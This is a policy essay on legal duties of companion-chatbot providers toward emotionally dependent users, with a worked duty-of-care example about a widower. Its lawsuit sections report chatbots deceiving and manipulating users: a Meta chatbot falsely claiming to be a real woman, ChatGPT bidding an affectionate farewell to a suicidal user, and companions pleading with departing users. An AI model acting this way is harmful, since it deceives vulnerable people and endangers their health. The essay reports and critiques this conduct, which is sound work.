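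The Measures do not define dependence. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an official at China's electronics standards institute calls for standards to support the Measures. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental state. That would cover grieving and depressed adults, but require providers to make even more sensitive judgements.

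Fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious cases and 200,000 yuan where a breach endangers life or health and causes harm. But the authorities can also order a company to stop the service. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, reports that the Measures have already led Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's major AI platforms, to suspend customised features including virtual romantic partners and recreations of the dead. The platforms suspended these features for all users instead of giving careful attention to the few at risk.

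### Markers of harm in British gambling

British gambling operators have had a duty to detect customers at risk for longer. Since September 2022, the Gambling Commission's licence conditions have required online operators to monitor every customer for markers of harm, including spending, time spent gambling, patterns of play, contact with customer services and use of limits. Operators must respond proportionately and check whether the response worked.

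When a gambling customer shows strong indicators of harm, the operator must act automatically, review how the automation worked in that customer's case, and let the customer contest the decision. It must also stop sending the customer marketing and new bonus offers. In 2023 the Gambling Commission agreed a £19.2 million settlement with William Hill's owner over failures in customer protection and anti-money-laundering controls. One new customer had spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

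The marketing rule is the part of the scheme most worth copying. A companion app could stop offering upgrades to anyone it flags as possibly dependent. The five in six people it flags by mistake would lose only advertisements, so the app wouldn't need an accurate detector. The company would also gain less from a user's dependence. The rest would be harder to copy, because attachment is harder to measure than gambling losses.

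### What a European company may choose not to know

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act takes nearly the opposite approach. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when a company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data such as health information. Article 13 would ban personalised pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm when the company knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would require companies to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer is in one of these groups.

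A rule that applies only when a company knows a user is vulnerable protects privacy, because a duty to identify every lonely customer would require companies to investigate all their customers. But it also rewards companies for not looking. A company that does look may still avoid responsibility, because a flag that is right one time in six falls far short of reasonable certainty. Raymond's provider could label him as probably dependent, charge him more for a subscription, and truthfully say it didn't know he was vulnerable.

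The gap is larger for advertising because Article 12 doesn't cover vulnerable adults as such. An advertiser could target Raymond's loneliness as long as it avoided sensitive data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but it left the ban out of the article.

### The same flag can protect or exploit

A list of lonely users is useful both to people who want to help them and to people who want to sell them something. Xin warns in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) that as users confide in a chatbot, it can identify their emotional vulnerabilities and use those vulnerabilities to encourage longer and more intense conversations.

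A detector may be accurate enough to exploit people long before it is accurate enough to protect them. In the invented case, five in six flagged users are not at risk, but a flagged user is still about 33 times as likely to be at risk as the average user. That makes the list very useful to a company selling companionship to lonely people, since advertising to the wrong users costs it almost nothing. A provider that wants to telephone a lonely user's relative cannot be wrong so often.

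There are precedents both for the temptation to exploit signs of vulnerability and for putting data collected to help people to other uses. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could work out when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook said that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. In 2022, Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, stopped sharing anonymised data from its conversations with Loris, a customer service software company it had founded, after Politico reported on the arrangement.

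Banning detection altogether would stop its protective use but leave the underlying data in place. A companion that adjusts its tone to a sad user is already detecting sadness, and the provider usually stores the conversation anyway. A better privacy objection is that a label such as "possibly suicidal" is much easier to search, leak or demand in a court case than two years of chat, and it may stay attached to a user long after a bad week has passed.

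### When users hide their distress

Some people talk to a chatbot because it won't act on what they say, like the respondent in the Elon survey who used AI to vent suicidal feelings. If these users learn that certain words bring a stranger into the conversation, they may avoid those words, present their feelings as a story, or move to an app with no safeguards. The provider would then see fewer warning signs and might mistake this for success.

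There is little evidence on how many users would do this. The risk is probably smallest when users know in advance what triggers each response and have chosen the contact themselves, and largest when an alert goes to a parent automatically. Callum would have good reason to stop confiding in his companion if he thought it might wake his mother. An alert might still be right if his life were in danger, but it would not be worth that risk if a flag only suggested that he was chatting too much.

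A purpose limit addresses exploitation more directly than secrecy does. The provider could use signs of distress or dependence only to protect the user, never for advertising, pricing, sales or prolonging the conversation. The limit should apply to every flag, however uncertain, to cover the cases that "reasonable certainty" leaves out. China's Measures ban manipulation and restrict sharing chats with third parties and training models on sensitive ones without separate consent, but they don't expressly limit how a provider uses a dependence flag inside its own product.

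Other safeguards would limit the damage if somebody broke that rule. Flags could expire after a few weeks unless new signs appear, and access to them could be limited to the safety team. Nguyen and colleagues ran their classifiers on their own machines so that no outside company received the chats, and a small companion app could do the same.

Outsiders could check compliance with the purpose limit without reading any user's conversations. For example, a regulator could open two sets of test accounts, write as a recently bereaved man in one and as a cheerful man of the same age in the other, and compare the prices, offers and late-night messages that each set receives.

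## The provider's duty of care

A provider whose records show Raymond, the recent widower, talking to his assistant later each night may know more about his condition than his daughter does. Whether it must act depends on its duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users, whether or not they ask for protection. Raymond doesn't have to do anything if the provider complies, but if it doesn't, someone has to enforce the duty, and the form of the duty determines who.

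| Form of duty | What the provider owes | Who acts if it fails | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | Reasonable care and a product without defects | An injured user or a bereaved relative | Yes |
| Statutory safety duty | The precautions in a statute or code | A regulator | No |
| Outcome duty | Good results for customers, with monitoring to prove it | A regulator | No |
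| Duty of loyalty | Not serving itself at the user's expense | The user or a regulator, depending on the law | Usually not |

### Lawsuits by users and their families

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty to be careful, breached it and so caused an injury. Under product liability, a company can be liable for a defect in its product even if it was careful. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, people who sue over chatbots typically make both claims and also allege that the company failed to warn them.

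Megan Garcia brought the first major case after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and she sued Google and Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI argued the First Amendment barred all such claims because they challenge expressive speech.

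In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) recounts that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

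Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after he died at the age of 16. In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against the company, including theirs (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

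Some of the newer plaintiffs are users who survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Mariah Hill, reports that she wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died and alleges that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Paul Hebert, who has written a book about dependency, says that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications he sent about suicide in 2025 (Tech Observer). Hebert asked for help before he sued, so he is not the kind of user protection usually misses.

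### Defect, causation and foreseeability

One of two ways to prove a design defect under California law is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raine family makes this argument about ChatGPT. It also describes how Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life and received an affectionate farewell. A jury would be easy to persuade that ordinary consumers expect a safer response than that, but it is much less clear that they expect an assistant not to become the best part of a widower's day.

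The other way is to show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the court can consider whether a safer design was feasible. The wellness app Flourish gave no manipulative replies in the goodbye audit, so a company would struggle to argue that a companion has to plead with users who are leaving.

Causation is harder to prove. California requires the defect or carelessness to be a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. In response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI has argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he misused the product by getting around its safeguards. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation unless the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse.

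The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, may avoid some of these difficulties. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. This suggests what they talked about, but not how the conversations affected him.

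Experiments with chatbots cannot settle a case like this for either side. They measure average effects over a few weeks, while a court has to decide what happened to one person, often with a complete transcript. A plaintiff could therefore win even if chatbots do most people no harm.

The plaintiff must show that the company could have anticipated this general kind of harm, even if not the exact events, to prove foreseeability. Tech Justice Law argues in another case that an adult's death was a foreseeable result of releasing GPT-4o without meaningful safety testing. Foreseeability becomes easier to argue with every warning that companies publish. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning or heightened attachment. Since then, no large provider can plausibly claim that it did not anticipate either.

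Negligence law also generally requires a company that carelessly injures someone to pay for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have suffered less. Browning describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had been confused at times since a stroke. A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died three days later. Meta may not have known about his stroke, but a chatbot shouldn't invite anyone to meet a person who doesn't exist.

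### People who never sue

A lawsuit usually comes after serious harm, and it needs a claimant. Wrongful death cases depend on relatives who find the transcripts and can bear years of litigation, and the most isolated users may have no such relatives.

Raymond currently has no legal case. Courts are reluctant to compensate people for emotional harm alone when the defendant was merely careless. Months of poor sleep and neglected friends would be hard to turn into a claim, and Raymond doesn't believe that anyone has injured him.

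Outside organisations that notice harm to a user may not be able to sue on the user's behalf. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A bereavement charity that noticed its members gradually turning to chatbots instead could face a similar obstacle.

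Lawsuits can protect people who never sue. After families sued Character.AI, the company ended open-ended chat for every user it knew was a minor. But this protection comes late, and companies mostly fix the problems that lead to lawsuits, so they have much less to fear from a user's slow dependence than from a user's death.

Some claimants were never users. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions (Fortune (2025)). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the two deaths (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He ruled on the overlap with cases in state court, not on whether OpenAI was at fault.

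Families of seven people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI for failing to notify the police about the alleged shooter. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who were present filed complaints in September. No setting or warning on ChatGPT could have helped these victims, so the case for a duty that doesn't depend on the user is strong. But if the plaintiffs win, providers will have a reason to report more users to the police, and most of the people an imperfect detector flags are not dangerous.

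State attorneys general can sue without an injured claimant, so they can act for people who will never complain. On 14 October 2026, eight of them announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued an AI companion company over its protection of minors. But attorneys general, too, have mostly acted after harm was widely reported.

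### Britain's Online Safety Act

A statutory safety duty requires precautions before anyone is hurt. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, online services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including content that encourages suicide, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal content. The regulator, Ofcom, can investigate without a complaint and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

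Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to services where users can share chatbots they have made, as on Character.AI, and to AI tools that search several websites. It also covers AI tools that generate pornography, which must check users' ages. A chatbot that only talks to one user, without searching the web or sharing content, fell outside these categories. In February 2026, the government announced that it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

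Even with that extension, the Act would do little for Raymond, because ministers in 2022 dropped plans for wider duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. His assistant could keep him company for six hours a day without producing anything illegal. The Act would protect him only if the assistant encouraged suicide.

### The Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". In July 2024 the authority extended this rule, the Consumer Duty, to products that firms no longer sell. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also monitor customers' outcomes and check whether some groups do worse than others.

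The duty builds on the FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, which lists four sources of vulnerability: poor health, life events, low resilience and low capability. Bereavement is a life event, so Raymond would qualify without showing that grief had impaired his judgement. Firms should look for signs of vulnerability rather than wait for customers to disclose it. Under the duty, they use the category to compare results, so a bank can find that bereaved customers pay more in fees without deciding which of them is truly vulnerable. This answers Goanta's objection that such a wide category protects nobody, which is relevant here because about half of British adults have at least one of the four characteristics.

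Customers can complain to an ombudsman, but they cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty itself. People who never complain therefore depend on firms to follow the duty and on the FCA to enforce it.

The clearest sign that this approach can work comes from GAP car insurance, which tops up an ordinary insurer's payout when a car is written off. The FCA found that insurers paid out only 6% of premiums in claims, while some sellers took up to 70% in commission. In February 2024, after pressure from the FCA, firms with about 80% of the market agreed to pause sales. Some resumed within months after cutting commissions. Buyers who never compare policies got a better deal, or were spared a bad one, without doing anything. The FCA also relied on older rules requiring insurance to offer fair value, so the result can't be credited to the Consumer Duty alone.

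The evidence on savings is weaker. Before the duty took effect, the FCA found that nine large providers had passed on only 28% of the rise in the Bank of England's rate to customers with easy-access accounts, where people often leave money and forget about it. It told firms to justify low rates and to prompt customers to consider better accounts, though a prompt won't help customers who never open their bank's letters. Rates on these accounts rose later in 2023, but the Bank had raised its own rate again that August, so the duty may not have caused the increase.

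The FCA's 2025 review of the treatment of vulnerable customers found good practice at many firms. But vulnerable customers still reported worse experiences than others, and some firms were not monitoring these customers' outcomes properly.

The duty seems to have helped disengaged customers most when the FCA could point to a bad number and make firms change the product. A chatbot regulator would need similar numbers, and might ask a provider to compare bereaved users with others on how often they chat past midnight, how many try to cut down and how many succeed. None of these measures is as clear as a 6% payout, but a provider would learn more from them than from a satisfaction score.

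### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers know intimate things about their clients, who can't easily check their work. The law therefore makes these professionals fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests before their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar, though lighter, duties. In his view, a company that invites people to trust it with their information should not use that information against them. He responded to free speech objections by pointing out that American law has long restricted what professionals may do with a client's secrets.

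*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) argues that a company should not process data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. This duty suits companion chatbots better than it suits most websites, because chatbots work by winning the user's trust. It would forbid a provider from using Raymond's grief to sell him a subscription, even if he could afford it and felt no worse afterwards. Courts can often make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profits without proof that the client lost anything, which would avoid the problem of proving emotional harm.

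A duty of loyalty to users faces a serious difficulty, which Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and if the company earns more when users stay longer, the directors can't be loyal to both groups. Doctors also earn money from patients, but their income does not usually depend on keeping patients ill.

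The conflict is real, and it is a reason to spell out what loyalty forbids. Profiting from a user's distress is a good candidate for prohibition. A broader duty to pursue the user's "best interests" would again raise the problem of Joanne, who considers her relationship with her chatbot to be in her best interests. A provider could cite that duty to justify taking the chatbot away from her.

A duty of loyalty also does little about attachment that nobody exploits. If Raymond's assistant never pleads with him or tries to sell him anything, and he still talks to it all evening, its provider may have been perfectly loyal. Protecting him would also require a duty of care.

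### An open-ended duty

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) proposes a single duty that would require providers of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The duty would be open-ended, so a provider could not meet it just by completing a list of required measures.

They reached this proposal by comparing Australia's online safety code, the 2025 laws of New York and California, and OpenAI's own policies. They sort the measures into three classes. "Locks and blocks" keep people away from harmful content, such as by age checks or moderation. Relational measures address an unhealthy relationship between user and chatbot. Accountability measures let outsiders check what the provider does and penalise the provider.

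| Regime | Locks and blocks | Relational measures | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's code | Age checks and limits on harmful content | Few | Complaints, annual reports, fines of nearly A$50 million |
| New York and California, 2025 laws | Suicide protocols; in California, limits on sexual content for minors | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Mainly legal action after a breach; some reporting in California |
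| OpenAI's policies | Age prediction and moderation | Responses to emotional reliance; calmer models for users in distress | Little that outsiders can check or enforce |

None of the regimes fully combines all three classes. Fraser and colleagues consider Australia's the most balanced model, because industry drafts the code and a regulator approves and enforces it. (The paper discloses that Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with that regulator.) They rate OpenAI's relational measures as the most advanced, but nobody can make the company keep them.

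Both states have since passed stronger laws. New York's S9051B includes age checks, a ban on emotional appeals and penalties that the attorney general can pursue. This arguably brings all three classes together for minors, but adults still get much less protection.

Fraser and colleagues argue that even a regime with all three would fall short, because it would target a list of known risks. They trace those risks to the provider's power over people who rely on it emotionally. Providers gain from that reliance, while families and public services bear much of the burden when it goes wrong. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution. The analogy is imperfect because, unlike pollution, the product gives many users something they value, but the incentive is similar.

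They also suggest that coroners could record whether a chatbot was involved in a suicide. This would cost little, and regulators would learn about deaths in families that never sue.

### Vague duties and safe harbours

ITIF, a technology think tank, criticises the "duty of loyalty" that a North Carolina bill would impose on companion platforms and the "duty of care" in a federal bill on children's online safety. It calls such language vague and undefined by existing case law. To avoid liability, companies may overcorrect and make companions harder to use for minors, or even for everyone.

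Companies have behaved roughly as ITIF predicts. Character.AI withdrew its main feature from all minors, and three Chinese platforms suspended virtual partners for all users under rules that don't define excessive dependence. When a company can't tell what reasonable care means, removing the feature is safest for the company, but not necessarily for users who suddenly lose a companion.

Character.AI faced claims under ordinary negligence and product liability law, not under a new statute. American providers already have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. A statute could make liability more predictable if a regulator explained in advance what it expects of providers.

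Britain's Online Safety Act includes a safe harbour. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a provider that follows the measures in them counts as having complied with the corresponding duties. A small company can therefore follow the code without hiring lawyers to work out what counts as reasonable. A provider may use other measures instead, but then has to show that they fulfil the duties.

Fraser and colleagues object to this feature. They argue that Britain set out to create a broad duty of care, but pressure for certainty turned it into a set of fairly specific rules. A provider that has followed every rule has no further reason to worry about a user whom the rules don't describe. Fraser and colleagues would keep codes as guidance, but following them would not be enough to show that a provider had met its duty.

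The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty is open-ended, because following the regulator's long guidance does not guarantee that a firm has complied. Banks still offer current accounts under it, so an open-ended duty need not drive useful products off the market. But banks are large, licensed and used to supervision, whereas a company with ten employees that makes a companion app might leave the country.

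A compromise would be to presume that a provider has complied if it follows the code, unless it ignored serious harm shown in its own records. A small app could then work from a checklist, but a provider that knew thousands of its users were losing sleep and did nothing could not use the checklist as a defense. Providers would also have to keep and review such records, because otherwise the exception would give them a reason not to look for harm.

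### When Raymond's use rises from one hour to six

Suppose the time Raymond spends talking to his assistant has risen in the past month from one hour a day to six. He has not complained, mentioned suicide or opened the settings. His use is now about 13 times that of the heaviest user in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, so the trial is of little use in judging his case.

An old formula helps to work out what reasonable care requires. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

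B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it shows why the duty of care can require one precaution and not another.

Suppose 1,000 users show the same jump as Raymond, and 100 of them are heading for serious harm, a loss of 1,000 points each. A message asking how they are would annoy each user by 1 point and prevent five of the 100 harms. P is then 0.005 and P × L is 5, which is more than the burden of 1, so the provider should send it. A lockout after two hours would prevent 20 harms, so P × L is 20. But if it burdened each of the other 900 users by 30 points, the average burden across all 1,000 would be 27, and reasonable care would not require it. These numbers are invented and leave out any distress the lockout would cause the 100.

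| What the provider learns | What reasonable care would require |
|---|---|
| Daily use has gone from one hour to six | Check that he is typing and hasn't just left the app open; stop sales offers and unprompted messages |
| The pattern lasts two weeks | Tell him the figures in the daytime, ask about his sleep and whom he sees, and offer a limit |
| He says he is writing a memoir of his wife and sleeping well | Believe him, and ask again in a month |
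| He says he can't stop, or no longer sees his daughter | Help him set a limit, suggest his doctor or a bereavement group, and check later whether anything has changed |
| He talks about joining his wife | Follow the crisis protocol, with a trained person reviewing the conversation |

The provider can take the steps in the first row without a diagnosis, because they would hardly burden Raymond if he is fine. It already counts his messages, and a change from his usual habits is better evidence of a problem than crossing a fixed threshold.

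The daytime conversation matters most, because Raymond doesn't yet know that he has a problem and may not realise that one hour has become six. The assistant could tell him this plainly and make it as easy to accept a limit as to refuse one. The limit should exclude his pension letters, or he may refuse it for a practical reason.

If he understands and wants to carry on, the provider should mostly let him. It should not ring his daughter without his permission, cut him off at midnight or make the assistant suddenly cold. But it should keep the sales offers switched off, and it should keep checking even after he gives a reassuring answer, because a man who is embarrassed about his evenings may well say that he is fine.

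The provider should also keep a record of what it saw, what it did and whether it helped. If something later went wrong, a company would have a good defence if it had asked Raymond twice and adjusted its approach, but not if it had logged six hours of use a day and used the figure only to forecast revenue.

At present, little would happen to that second company unless Raymond came to serious harm. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that three American advocacy groups published in June, addresses his situation more directly. It defines emotional dependence as relying on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. Its definition of compulsive usage covers persistent use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping or socialising. Raymond could meet both definitions without complaining to anyone. His provider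 would have to assess these risks and publish the results at least every quarter, but it would have to disable the features that create them for users under 18 and not for adults.
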